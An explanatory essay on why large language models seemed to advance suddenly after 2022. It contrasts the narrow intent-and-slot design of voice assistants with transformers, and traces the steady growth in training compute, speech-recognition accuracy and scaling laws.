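# Why large language models seemed to advance suddenly after 2022

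## What happened between 2011 and 2022, and what seemed sudden about it

By 2021, voice assistants, which are programs that act on spoken requests, were common in homes. According to Amazon's internal figures, a quarter of American homes had at least one device with its assistant, Alexa. Setting timers, playing music and answering basic questions were by far the most popular uses, according to *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), an article by Voicebot, a news site that regularly surveys users of voice assistants. Amazon objected that customers also often used Alexa to shop, stream video and control their homes.

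On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that converses in typed text, to the public for free. Roose (2022), in the New York Times column *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, said it could produce jokes, working computer code and college-level essays. Other early users got it to write an academic essay on theories of nationalism and a history of an Ohio-Indiana War that never took place. Lopez (2022), in *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, thought a human could have written both. Kahn (2022), in *Is ChatGPT the end of trust?*, called the program "shockingly good" at imitating human writing in almost any format.

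People who knew talking computers only from smart speakers had good reason to see a leap between those two moments, barely a year apart. Roose was astonished too, but he told his readers that the technology was not strictly new. ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released in 2020, and the technology's history goes back well before that.

### The basic vocabulary

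A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through layers of simple units. For example, it might turn the brightness of each dot in a photograph into a score for each thing the photograph might show. Every connection between units has an adjustable strength, and these strengths are most of the network's parameters. A computer, not a programmer, sets the parameters through training. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and goes on to the next example, often many millions of times. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers.

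Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

A language model is a system that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In an example from Warden's *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models*, the likely next words after "Move it over" include "to", "there" and "more". For decades engineers treated such models as one small part of a larger system. A speech recogniser, for example, cannot tell "their" from "there" by sound, so it can use a language model to pick the word that more often follows the previous words. A model can also pick up facts by learning to predict text. Given the question "What color is the sky?" and the opening of an answer, a good enough model will probably continue with "blue", because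 the text it learned from contains that pairing so often. Warden counts this as having acquired some knowledge of the world.

A large language model has billions of parameters and learns from a very large amount of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict text in general. Adapting it to a particular use comes later and used to be laborious, because developers typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of a new task to get strong results (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

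The transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier language systems mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, so each step can begin only after the previous one finishes. A transformer relates the words of a passage directly to one another, using a calculation called attention to determine how much each word should influence the processing of each of the others. This allows computers to do much of the training in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, which was developed at Google. The larger version in the paper took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

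A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Researchers use it to compare systems and measure progress, at least on those problems.

### The main dates

The events below include products that anyone could buy or try, and research that few people outside the field heard about.

| Date | Event | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Siri | Apple's voice assistant, on the iPhone 4S |
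| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | A neural network that recognises objects in photographs |
| November 2014 | Alexa | Amazon's voice assistant, in the Echo loudspeaker |
| May 2016 | Google Assistant | Google's voice assistant, for phones and the home |
| Summer 2017 | Transformer | A neural network design, first tested on translation |
| 2018 | GPT and BERT | Pretrained transformers from OpenAI and Google |
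| June 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI's free chatbot |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI's next large language model |

Siri went on sale on 14 October 2011, still in beta. Apple (2011) advertised it for making calls, sending messages, setting reminders, finding local businesses and looking up facts. Amazon launched the Echo on 6 November 2014. *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa* (Lorenzetti, 2014), published the same day, described it as working much like Siri. Customers needed an invitation to buy one until the following June. By then, according to Amazon (2015), the company had added audiobooks, sports scores, traffic reports and control of household lights. Google's chief executive presented a third assistant on 18 May 2016. *I/O* (Pichai, 2016) suggested that people might ask it to play a song, set a timer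 for the oven, check a flight or turn on the lights.

Five years later, Voicebot still found music and timers at the top of the list. The assistants matched each request to a fixed set of commands, and although the companies kept adding commands, talking to an assistant in 2021 felt much like talking to one in 2016.

Research did not always advance smoothly. From 2010 to 2017 an annual competition tested programs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories an image belonged to, and it made an error when all five were wrong. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The 2012 runner-up, which used older techniques, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes 2012 as a turning point.

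The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters and half a million units, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It was the only deep-learning entry that year, and there had been none in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). On this benchmark, the yearly improvement that people associate with deep learning began with AlexNet, which cut the winning error by more than nine percentage points in one year. By 2013 the great majority of teams had switched to the same kind of network. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, the contest's last year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, estimates that a trained person gets about 5% wrong.

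The transformer attracted far less notice at first. Vaswani and colleagues presented it as a better translation system, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German result by more than two points on BLEU, a score that compares machine translations with human ones. Reactions varied even among specialists. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Christopher Potts, chair of linguistics at Stanford University, said that the paper had passed him by. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembered colleagues concluding that transformers were "just a flash in the pan". Nazneen Rajani, then a doctoral student, recalled that her reading group thought the paper looked like a turning point.

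Opinion shifted after October 2018, when Google's BERT and OpenAI's less famous GPT began to break records on many language benchmarks. Models also grew quickly, from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, according to Brown and colleagues, whose own model, GPT-3, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could attempt a new task without further training, given a short instruction and a few examples in its input. It could also write news articles that readers had difficulty telling from human ones, but it still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests.

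### Capability, usefulness and visibility

People who call the advance sudden may mean a jump in capability, usefulness or visibility. Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it competently, usefulness is how much it helps a person with a task they actually have, and visibility is how many people notice it. Any of these can jump while the other two stay roughly the same.

Some researchers saw how capable GPT-3 was well before most of the public did. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access in 2020 and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that it looked as if he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, rated about two-thirds of the common-sense knowledge GPT-3 produced as good, while that of its predecessor, GPT-2, had been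 close to worthless. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, felt almost as if he had a secret, because he could amaze people just by bringing them over to his laptop. Roose mentions a flurry of excitement at the time, but the general public had no free, easy-to-use website for trying a model this strong until ChatGPT.

Choi's estimate also shows that a program's capability can grow faster than its usefulness. Going from near zero to two-thirds right is enormous progress in research terms, but someone who needs a correct answer from the program still has to check everything.

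ChatGPT's launch mainly made language models more visible to the public. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022). Much of what amazed people in December had therefore existed for months, although some of the improvement came from further training to make the model converse. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that she had spoken to a journalist perhaps once or twice in her life before ChatGPT. Afterwards she appeared on the American television programme *60 Minutes*.

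A product can reach many people without being useful for everything its maker intends. Amazon hoped people would use Alexa to shop by voice, but in a 2020 survey that Fortune (2022) cited, 2% of respondents regularly used voice shopping tools and 63% had no interest in them. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, moderators at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily barred answers from ChatGPT because users were flooding the site with incorrect or incomplete ones. Yet Roose, who reported the ban, thought the chatbot was good at another programming task, helping programmers find and fix errors in their own code.

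Whether language models advanced suddenly after 2022 depends on whether one means public attention, usefulness or capability. Public attention did jump, on a date that can be identified exactly. Usefulness has no single date, because a system can become good enough for one task years before it is good enough for another. Capability is the hardest to judge from a list of releases, and specialists felt the shock at different times. Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine that he had not predicted ChatGPT, but that his experience with GPT-3 had prepared him for it. For Iz Beltagy, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, the shock came with ChatGPT, when many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. The following week, at a leading conference in the field, he heard someone ask whether that conference would be the last.

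## How voice assistants worked and why they stayed narrow

Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant were intent-and-slot systems. An intent is the action a person wants, such as starting a timer, and a slot is a detail the action needs, such as how long the timer should run. Engineers listed the intents in advance, and the assistant matched each request to one of them and filled in its slots. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Amazon engineers on Alexa's design, compares an intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's inputs.

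### A request that works

Suppose that someone in a kitchen says, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes."

The device checks incoming sound for its wake word, in this case "Alexa". In the newer home assistant described in *Homebot* (2026), a match triggers a brief acknowledgement, opens a session and starts speech recognition. Because the check runs locally, the heavier processing happens only when someone addresses the device.

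The speech recogniser then turns the sound into text, using a language model to choose between words that sound alike. When someone used an add-on, Alexa's recogniser also drew on the sentences the add-on's developer had listed, which made it more likely to recognise the expected commands.

Next, an intent classifier chooses one intent from the list, and a slot filler labels the words. *Fast and Scalable Expansion of Natural Language Understanding Functionality for Intelligent Agents* (Goyal, Metallinou and Matsoukas, 2018) describes a neural network for Alexa that does both, producing one intent for the whole sentence and one slot label for each word. Here the intent would be something like "SetTimer". The words "ten minutes" would get the label "duration", and the other words would get a label meaning that they fill no slot.

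Finally, a handler, which is ordinary code that a programmer has written for a particular intent, carries out the command. For a timer, it receives the intent and the slots, starts a countdown and returns a short text, perhaps "Ten minutes, starting now", which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018) describes the same order in a separate system for building voice assistants: speech to text, intent, slots, then an action or a spoken answer.

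This design suits timers well because people ask for them in a limited number of ways, and the request contains everything the handler needs. The design is also predictable. Part of Alexa's language system used fixed rules that Amazon's software compiled from developers' example sentences. According to Kumar and colleagues, this guaranteed that the system would recognise every one of those examples.

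### A request that fails

Suppose the same person says, "Move my dinner so that it fits my last meeting." A human assistant would open the calendar, see that the last meeting ends at half past seven, and move the dinner from seven to eight.

The wake word and the speech recogniser work as before, and the recogniser will probably get every word right because the words are common. The intent classifier may also succeed, if the calendar has an intent for moving an event. "Dinner" fills the slot for the event, but the slot for the new time needs something like "eight o'clock", and the sentence contains only "so that it fits my last meeting". To turn those words into a time, the system would have to find the meeting, read when it ends and decide what "fits" means. Finding the meeting is a separate request with its own intent.

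The usual design could not represent one request inside another. *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Driving directions to the Eagles game". Getting directions is one intent and finding the game is another, but typical systems allowed only one intent per request and one slot label per word. The destination slot could hold the words "the Eagles game" but not the search needed to turn them into an address.

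So the handler for moving the dinner receives a request with no usable time, and it can either give up or ask for one. Alexa had a standard routine for asking about a missing slot. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user orders a cab and Alexa asks where to. But if the assistant asks "What time?", the user has to open the calendar and work out the answer, which is what they wanted the assistant to do.

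An engineer could fix this request by adding an intent for moving one event to follow another, with a slot for each event. But "move my dinner after my last meeting, unless Anna is coming" would still fail.

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, tried to find out how often people ask for such things. They had crowdworkers write requests for an assistant that could help with navigation and events, and collected about 45,000. In a sample of 100 checked by hand, 30% did not fit the traditional design. The share in everyday use was probably lower, because the collection deliberately included trips to events and because the workers were inventing requests without a device that might fail to handle them. Still, the result suggests that people would ask for more than the assistants could do if they thought it would work.

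*Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device* (2023) calls the flat list of slots "clumsy or impossible" to use for requests such as two commands joined by "and". The researchers labelled about 27,000 conversations in a format that allows nesting, then made a flattened copy of the labels. Their model got 62.2% of turns exactly right with the nested labels and 53.5% with the flattened ones.

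Researchers had identified this limitation and were working on replacements. Gupta and colleagues let a slot contain another intent, and their best model got the whole structure right for 78.5% of test requests. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Bufe, Burkett and colleagues, 2020) went further, describing a Microsoft system that translates each request into a small program and records everything mentioned so far. In one example, the user learns of a planning meeting at nine and asks, "What do I have after that?" The system writes a program that reads the meeting's end time and searches for an event that starts later. The dinner request needs the same kind of reasoning.

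This made it possible to combine abilities, but the programs could only call functions that engineers had supplied, such as one for finding an event. Training the system required some 40,000 dialogues about calendars, places, people and weather, with a correct program for every turn.

### What each new ability required

Goyal and colleagues use recipes to show what adding a new subject to Alexa involved. A developer first defined an intent, "FindRecipeIntent", and a slot, "FoodItem". The developer then wrote typical sentences, such as "find a recipe for chicken", and a list of foods. Amazon's tools removed the food from each sentence to make a template, then filled the templates with foods from the list to produce more training sentences, such as "find a recipe for pasta".

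That covered only the obvious phrasings, so developers had to collect more sentences, write variations by hand and extend the lists, which Goyal and colleagues describe as slow work that needs a lot of data. After release, developers could also sample and label real requests. But people would not use a new ability much until it worked reasonably well, so the most useful data arrived last. Someone also had to write the code that found the recipes.

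Outside developers rarely had the time or expertise for all this. Goyal and colleagues looked at about 200 subjects that developers had added to Alexa. The median one had three intents, 42 example phrases and one slot with a list of 11 values. A request phrased in an unexpected way could easily fall outside what the developer had covered.

Amazon's researchers made better use of the few examples available for each new subject by first training a network on four million labelled requests from Alexa's established subjects, then adjusting it to the new one. The median share of requests with at least one mistake in the intent or slots fell from 9.2% to 7.9%. The method resembles the pretraining of a language model, but it used labelled commands instead of general text. The network became better at recognising the intents that developers had defined, but it could not add new ones.

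New abilities could also interfere with old ones. Traditional assistants covered only tens of subjects, according to *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018), and engineers tried to define them so that each request clearly fit one subject. When a new subject overlapped with existing ones, redefining them meant relabelling the training data, which was slow and expensive. The alternative was to let thousands of subjects grow independently, but then the assistant had to choose between them. For example, several recipe add-ons might be able to answer "How can I bake an apple pie?"

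Amazon called Alexa's add-ons skills and kept them separate. A customer generally had to enable a skill first and then mention it by name, as in "What is trending on Twitter". While a skill was open, the customer could not use Alexa's own abilities, so a single request could not combine the two. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this made skills harder to reach and the conversation less natural. The separation also meant that a badly made skill could not spoil the rest of Alexa, and that developers did not have to compete for the same phrases. By November 2017, developers had published more than 25,000 skills.

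### How much speech recognition improved

While developers added commands by hand, deep learning transformed the earlier step of speech recognition. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a recogniser substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A rate of 20% means about one mistake for every five words.

Their standard test was Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012) compared an older statistical system with a seven-layer neural network, both trained on the same 309 hours of calls. The older system had an error rate of 23.6% and the network 16.1%. Even with more than six times as much training speech and extra processing to adapt to each speaker, the older method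 only reached 17.1%. The network's depth clearly mattered, since a network with the same number of parameters in a single layer did five percentage points worse.

By October 2016 a Microsoft system had brought the error rate down to 5.8%. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers. To get the human figure, Microsoft added the test recordings to a transcription firm's weekly workload without telling the transcribers. One person typed out each recording and another corrected it.

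IBM disputed the claim five months later. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three transcribers work independently and a fourth check the results. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* (2017), Microsoft announced on 20 August 2017 that it had matched the transcriber's 5.1% rate.

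The table also includes CallHome, a harder set of recordings in which friends and relatives talk freely.

| Year | System or people | Switchboard | CallHome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Older method, 309 hours of training speech | 23.6% | – | Yu and colleagues |
| 2012 | Older method, 2,000 hours | 17.1% | – | Yu and colleagues |
| 2012 | Deep network, 309 hours | 16.1% | – | Yu and colleagues |
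| 2016 | Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2016 | Transcribers at their usual pace | 5.9% | 11.3% | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2017 | IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% | Saon and colleagues |
| 2017 | Best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% | Saon and colleagues |
| 2017 | Microsoft's improved system | 5.1% | – | Microsoft |

"Human parity" therefore depended on how carefully the humans worked and on which recordings were used. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, so the systems had already been trained on most of the voices. On CallHome, IBM's system made about 50% more mistakes than the best transcriber. Telephone calls also differ from commands shouted across a kitchen, and Microsoft listed distant microphones in noisy rooms among the remaining problems.

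Deep networks explain only part of the fall in error rates after 2012. IBM's 2017 system also learned from nearly 2,000 hours of speech and combined several networks. Still, even measured from the first deep network's result, the error rate on the same test fell by more than two-thirds in five years.

For someone with a smart speaker, this meant that commands on the list worked more often, but it added no new ones. Even if a recogniser transcribed "Move my dinner so that it fits my last meeting" perfectly, the request would still fail because the assistant could not map it to its slots. Microsoft acknowledged the gap when it announced its record: "Moving from recognizing to understanding speech is the next major frontier for speech technology." Anyone who judged AI's progress by what a smart speaker could do would have missed most of the improvement.

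### Why the products stalled

By early 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called voice assistants "dumb as a rock". Firstpost's *AI Race* (2023), a reprinted New York Times article, quotes the remark and gives several explanations, from people who had worked on the assistants, of why they stayed narrow.

Siri's database made it slow to add features, according to John Burkey, an Apple engineer who was assigned to improve Siri in 2014. The database contained an enormous list of words, including the names of musicians and restaurants, in nearly two dozen languages. Adding a few phrases meant rebuilding all of it, which could take up to six weeks. A more complex feature, such as a new search tool, could take almost a year. Burkey saw no way for Siri to become a creative assistant like ChatGPT.

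Amazon's difficulty with Alexa was money. Shopping by voice had not caught on as the company hoped. A former Alexa executive thought Amazon had put too much into new hardware, including alarm clocks and microwaves that it sold at or below cost, and too little into making Alexa easy to extend. Customers had trouble finding and setting up Alexa's skills. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst who had been a consultant for Amazon, said the assistants never had an "App Store moment". In late 2022 the Alexa division was a major target of Amazon's 18,000 job cuts.

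According to *Google Assistant shuts down on devices as Gemini takes over* (Shah, 2026), Google put its assistant on its Pixel phones in October 2016 and on other companies' speakers, televisions and phones in 2017. Like Amazon before it, Google invited outside developers to add abilities, through a programme called Actions on Google. A former manager said that Google's engineers spent years trying to match Alexa with their own smart speakers and voice-controlled screens. Google put advertisements on these products, but they never brought in much revenue. It eventually realised that most people used the assistant for a few simple tasks, such as timers and music. In 2020 it shifted its attention back to phones.

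The companies gave a more positive account. Amazon told the newspaper that it was still optimistic and that customer engagement with Alexa had risen by 30% in the past year. Google said it remained committed to its assistant.

Much of this account comes from former employees, some of them unnamed, who were likely to notice the decisions they had disagreed with. Nadella also had a reason to be harsh, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

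### The design or the business

The former employees' complaints mix two explanations for why voice assistants stayed narrow. One is that the intent-and-slot design could never have led to a general assistant. The other is that the companies could have built something much better but spent their money on the wrong things.

Comparing Siri and Alexa favours the first explanation, the design they had in common. Amazon struggled to earn money from Alexa, but Siri stalled too, even though Apple did not need to earn money from it directly because it helped to sell iPhones. Slow updates cannot be the main reason either. Siri's database took weeks to rebuild, but Alexa also stayed narrow, even though Amazon designed its system so that a developer could train a new skill in minutes.

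They also had similar users. Usage figures are weak evidence that these people only wanted timers and music. Someone who has asked for help with a calendar three times without success will probably stop asking, and will keep setting timers because timers work.

The design also limited what better models could do. Kumar and colleagues expected language technology to change quickly, and Amazon's engineers sensibly chose a simple format for passing requests to skills, so that they could upgrade the technology later without breaking any skills. But even a much better model would have had to reduce each request to one intent and a few slots, because the skills could accept nothing else.

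More money probably wouldn't have produced a general assistant before 2020 either. An obvious alternative was to drop the fixed slots and train a neural network on whole conversations. But in 2020, Bufe and colleagues thought that such networks were flexible enough but had too little structure to learn the task properly. GPT-3, which could attempt new tasks without further training, only came out in June of that year.

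Business choices, more than the design, explain why Amazon made customers enable skills and call them by name, and why it developed microwaves. They may also explain part of the delay after 2020, when a different technology was available but the companies kept selling the old assistants. The design was the main reason nobody could reschedule dinner by voice in 2018, but it is a much weaker explanation for the same limitation in 2023.

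### How language models replaced the old designs

A language model can replace the middle steps of the chain. In *Homebot*, the wake word still starts the speech recogniser, and a synthesiser still reads out the answer. Between these steps, the text of the request goes to an AI agent, a program in which a language model can use tools such as a calendar or a light switch. The agent handles spoken and typed requests in the same way.

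For the dinner request, such a model could look up the last meeting, read when it ends and move the dinner, using the result of each step in the next. Engineers still have to connect the calendar, but they do not have to anticipate the user's exact request.

In 2025, Amazon introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built around language models. In June 2026, Apple announced a new Siri with models based on Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google decided to replace its own assistant with Gemini.

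Google first planned to replace Google Assistant with Gemini in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026*, and later aimed to finish by March 2026, but it missed both dates. In August it told users by email that it would start removing Google Assistant from Android phones on 4 September, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*. The change also affects tablets, watches, headphones and Android Auto, which connects a phone to a car's screen. Cars with Google's software built in keep the old assistant for now. By 28 September the removal seemed to be reaching users widely, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*.

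According to ETV Bharat's *Google Begins Phasing Out Assistant For Gemini On Android From September 4* (2026), Gemini's everyday tasks include Assistant's old jobs, such as alarms, timers, music and smart-home devices, but it should handle follow-up questions and natural conversation better than Assistant did.

Gemini may disappoint people on simple commands. The old assistant followed fixed rules for many of them, so the same words reliably led to the same action. A language model generates its output according to probabilities, so it may occasionally pick the wrong tool or misread a detail that the old system would have handled. The Decoder called the switch a real test of whether Gemini could match the old assistant's reliability at controlling a home or a phone, and ETV Bharat thought that some users would miss the simpler, more predictable behaviour. Both described this risk before the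 switch began, and neither had measured how often Gemini gets a timer wrong. Users who find it too unreliable will not be able to switch back.

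## What grew steadily: computing power, data and prediction accuracy

Language models could take over the assistants' jobs because researchers had spent more than a decade training neural networks with more computing power every year and giving language models far more text to learn from. Buyers of smart speakers could not see this build-up. The growth was steady in that training compute rose by roughly the same multiple each year, so the amount added each year kept getting larger.

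### The same multiple every year

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that AlexNet, the image network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-3 is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The yearly growth factor between them takes three steps to work out:

1. Divide the later figure by the earlier one. GPT-3 took about 660,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.
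2. Count the years. From 30 September 2012 to 28 May 2020 is 7.66 years.
3. Find the yearly factor that produces 660,000 over that time. This is 660,000^(1/7.66), or about 5.75.

Compute therefore grew nearly sixfold a year between these two models, doubling about every five months. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists for 2016, for Google's translation system GNMT, used 2% as much compute as GPT-3. If compute had grown by the same amount each year, the largest run would have used half as much as GPT-3 by September 2016, about halfway through the period.

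Estimates of the computing power used to train a single model are rough. Epoch AI's figure for the original transformer, for example, is about a third of the one that "Attention Is All You Need" gives for the larger version of the model. But an error of that size has little effect on the growth rate over so many years. If the ratio of GPT-3's training compute to AlexNet's were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the yearly growth factor would still be between 5.0 and 6.6.

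When something grows by a constant multiple each year, its recent growth always looks dramatic. If the largest training run uses five times as much compute each year as the year before, four fifths of the latest run's compute is an increase over the previous year's, and the largest run two years earlier used only 4% as much as the latest. This was as true in 2014 as in 2022, so to someone who looks at the field only occasionally, nearly everything seems each time to have happened since they last looked.

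The choice of models affects the result, as the table shows. The growth factors come from Epoch AI's estimates and dates.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GNMT | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 11× |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.9× |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.5× |
| Grok 4, from the company xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9× |

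A line fitted through many models measures growth more reliably than a few record holders do. Epoch AI's fit to 428 notable models since 2010 shows training compute growing 4.7× a year (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2), although the headline on the same page gives 4.4×. The line accounts for 60% of the variation. Much of the rest exists because researchers publish both small and huge models in the same month.

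Epoch AI also checked in 2024 whether the trend would have predicted later models. If computing power had grown four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3, the largest model in March 2023 would have used between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, which came out that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵. This is a good match, but the growth rate was based partly on models released after GPT-3. The earlier data alone could have supported any rate from threefold to sevenfold a year, which would have put the prediction for GPT-4 between about 0.7 and 7 × 10²⁵.

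### Where the computing power came from

Developers can get more training compute by buying more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. Most of the growth came from spending more money, according to Epoch AI. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). If compute grew about 4.5-fold a year over the same period, the amount of compute each dollar bought must have grown about 1.9-fold a year (4.5 ÷ 2.4).

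In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models, and nearly half among the five largest, to increases in the number of chips.

A cost that grows 2.4-fold a year rises about 80-fold in five years. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each. AlexNet's three creators were at a university, but no university could keep up with such rising costs for long.

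### What a model learns by predicting text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how badly it predicted. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, 0.7 if it was 50%, and zero if it was 100%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model has not seen.

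Nobody specifies how the model should lower its loss, and different kinds of knowledge help predict different sentences. After "The keys to the cabinet", "are" is a better guess than "is" because the verb agrees with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. A model that learns this rule will predict many other sentences better too. Knowing facts, such as the colour of the sky, also helps. "Ben had twelve eggs, dropped two and used half of the rest, which left him with" is harder to complete. The training data might include that exact sentence, but there are far too many like it to memorise, so a method for working out the answer would lower the loss on all of them.

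A low loss doesn't prove that a model has found such a method. The model may rely on a shortcut that works for most sentences and fails on unusual ones. Training also rewards predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

One training objective could serve many tasks because recipes, translations, summaries, computer programs and answers to exam questions are all text. A model that predicts text in general gets some practice at each of them, and the user chooses the task by typing a request. Amazon's recipe finder, by contrast, needed its own intent, example phrases and code. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) similarly argued that people can express most reasoning tasks in language and that the world's text supplies plenty of training material. The researchers trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then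 tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. The loss was slightly higher on the books and Wikipedia, but it fell in parallel with the loss on the web pages as the models grew.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two language models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on about 150 tasks: Gopher and the newer Chinchilla. Chinchilla was better at predicting text. It also did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests. DeepMind had not trained either model specifically for any of these tasks.

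The benefit was broad but uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. On five tests of common sense, systems trained for the specific test still beat it by about 8 to 32 percentage points. A general model gave acceptable results on many tasks, but anyone who needed the best result on one of them still had reason to build a specialised system.

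### How much a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each. When they chose the model size well for each amount of compute and had plenty of data, the results followed a simple formula:

L = (K / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and K is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into tokens. This is a power law, a formula in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. To find the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, divide the loss at 10C by the loss at C. The constant cancels out:

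L(10C) / L(C) = 10^(−0.050) ≈ 0.89

A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Starting from a loss of 3.0, three tenfold increases would bring it to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12, with each step a little smaller than the last. If compute grew fivefold a year, the loss would fall by about 8% a year. Halving the loss would take a millionfold increase in compute.

Model size and data follow similar laws. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, given enough data, and doubling the data lowered it by about 6%, given a big enough model. The shape of the network mattered little. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

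This regularity let anyone planning an expensive training run estimate a large model's loss from a series of small, cheap models. It was much less useful for predicting what the large model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, which researchers later discussed as emergent abilities. They also admitted that they had no good theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

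The trend could not continue forever, because language is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have some loss. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their formulas for compute and data would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the trend to break down by that point. GPT-4 passed that amount of compute three years later.

### Balancing model size and data

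A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, so the total compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

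Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. Developers largely followed this recommendation. The biggest models grew from 175 billion parameters in 2020 to 530 billion in 2021, while the amount of training text stayed at around 300 billion tokens. So data did not grow steadily in these years, at least among the best-known models.

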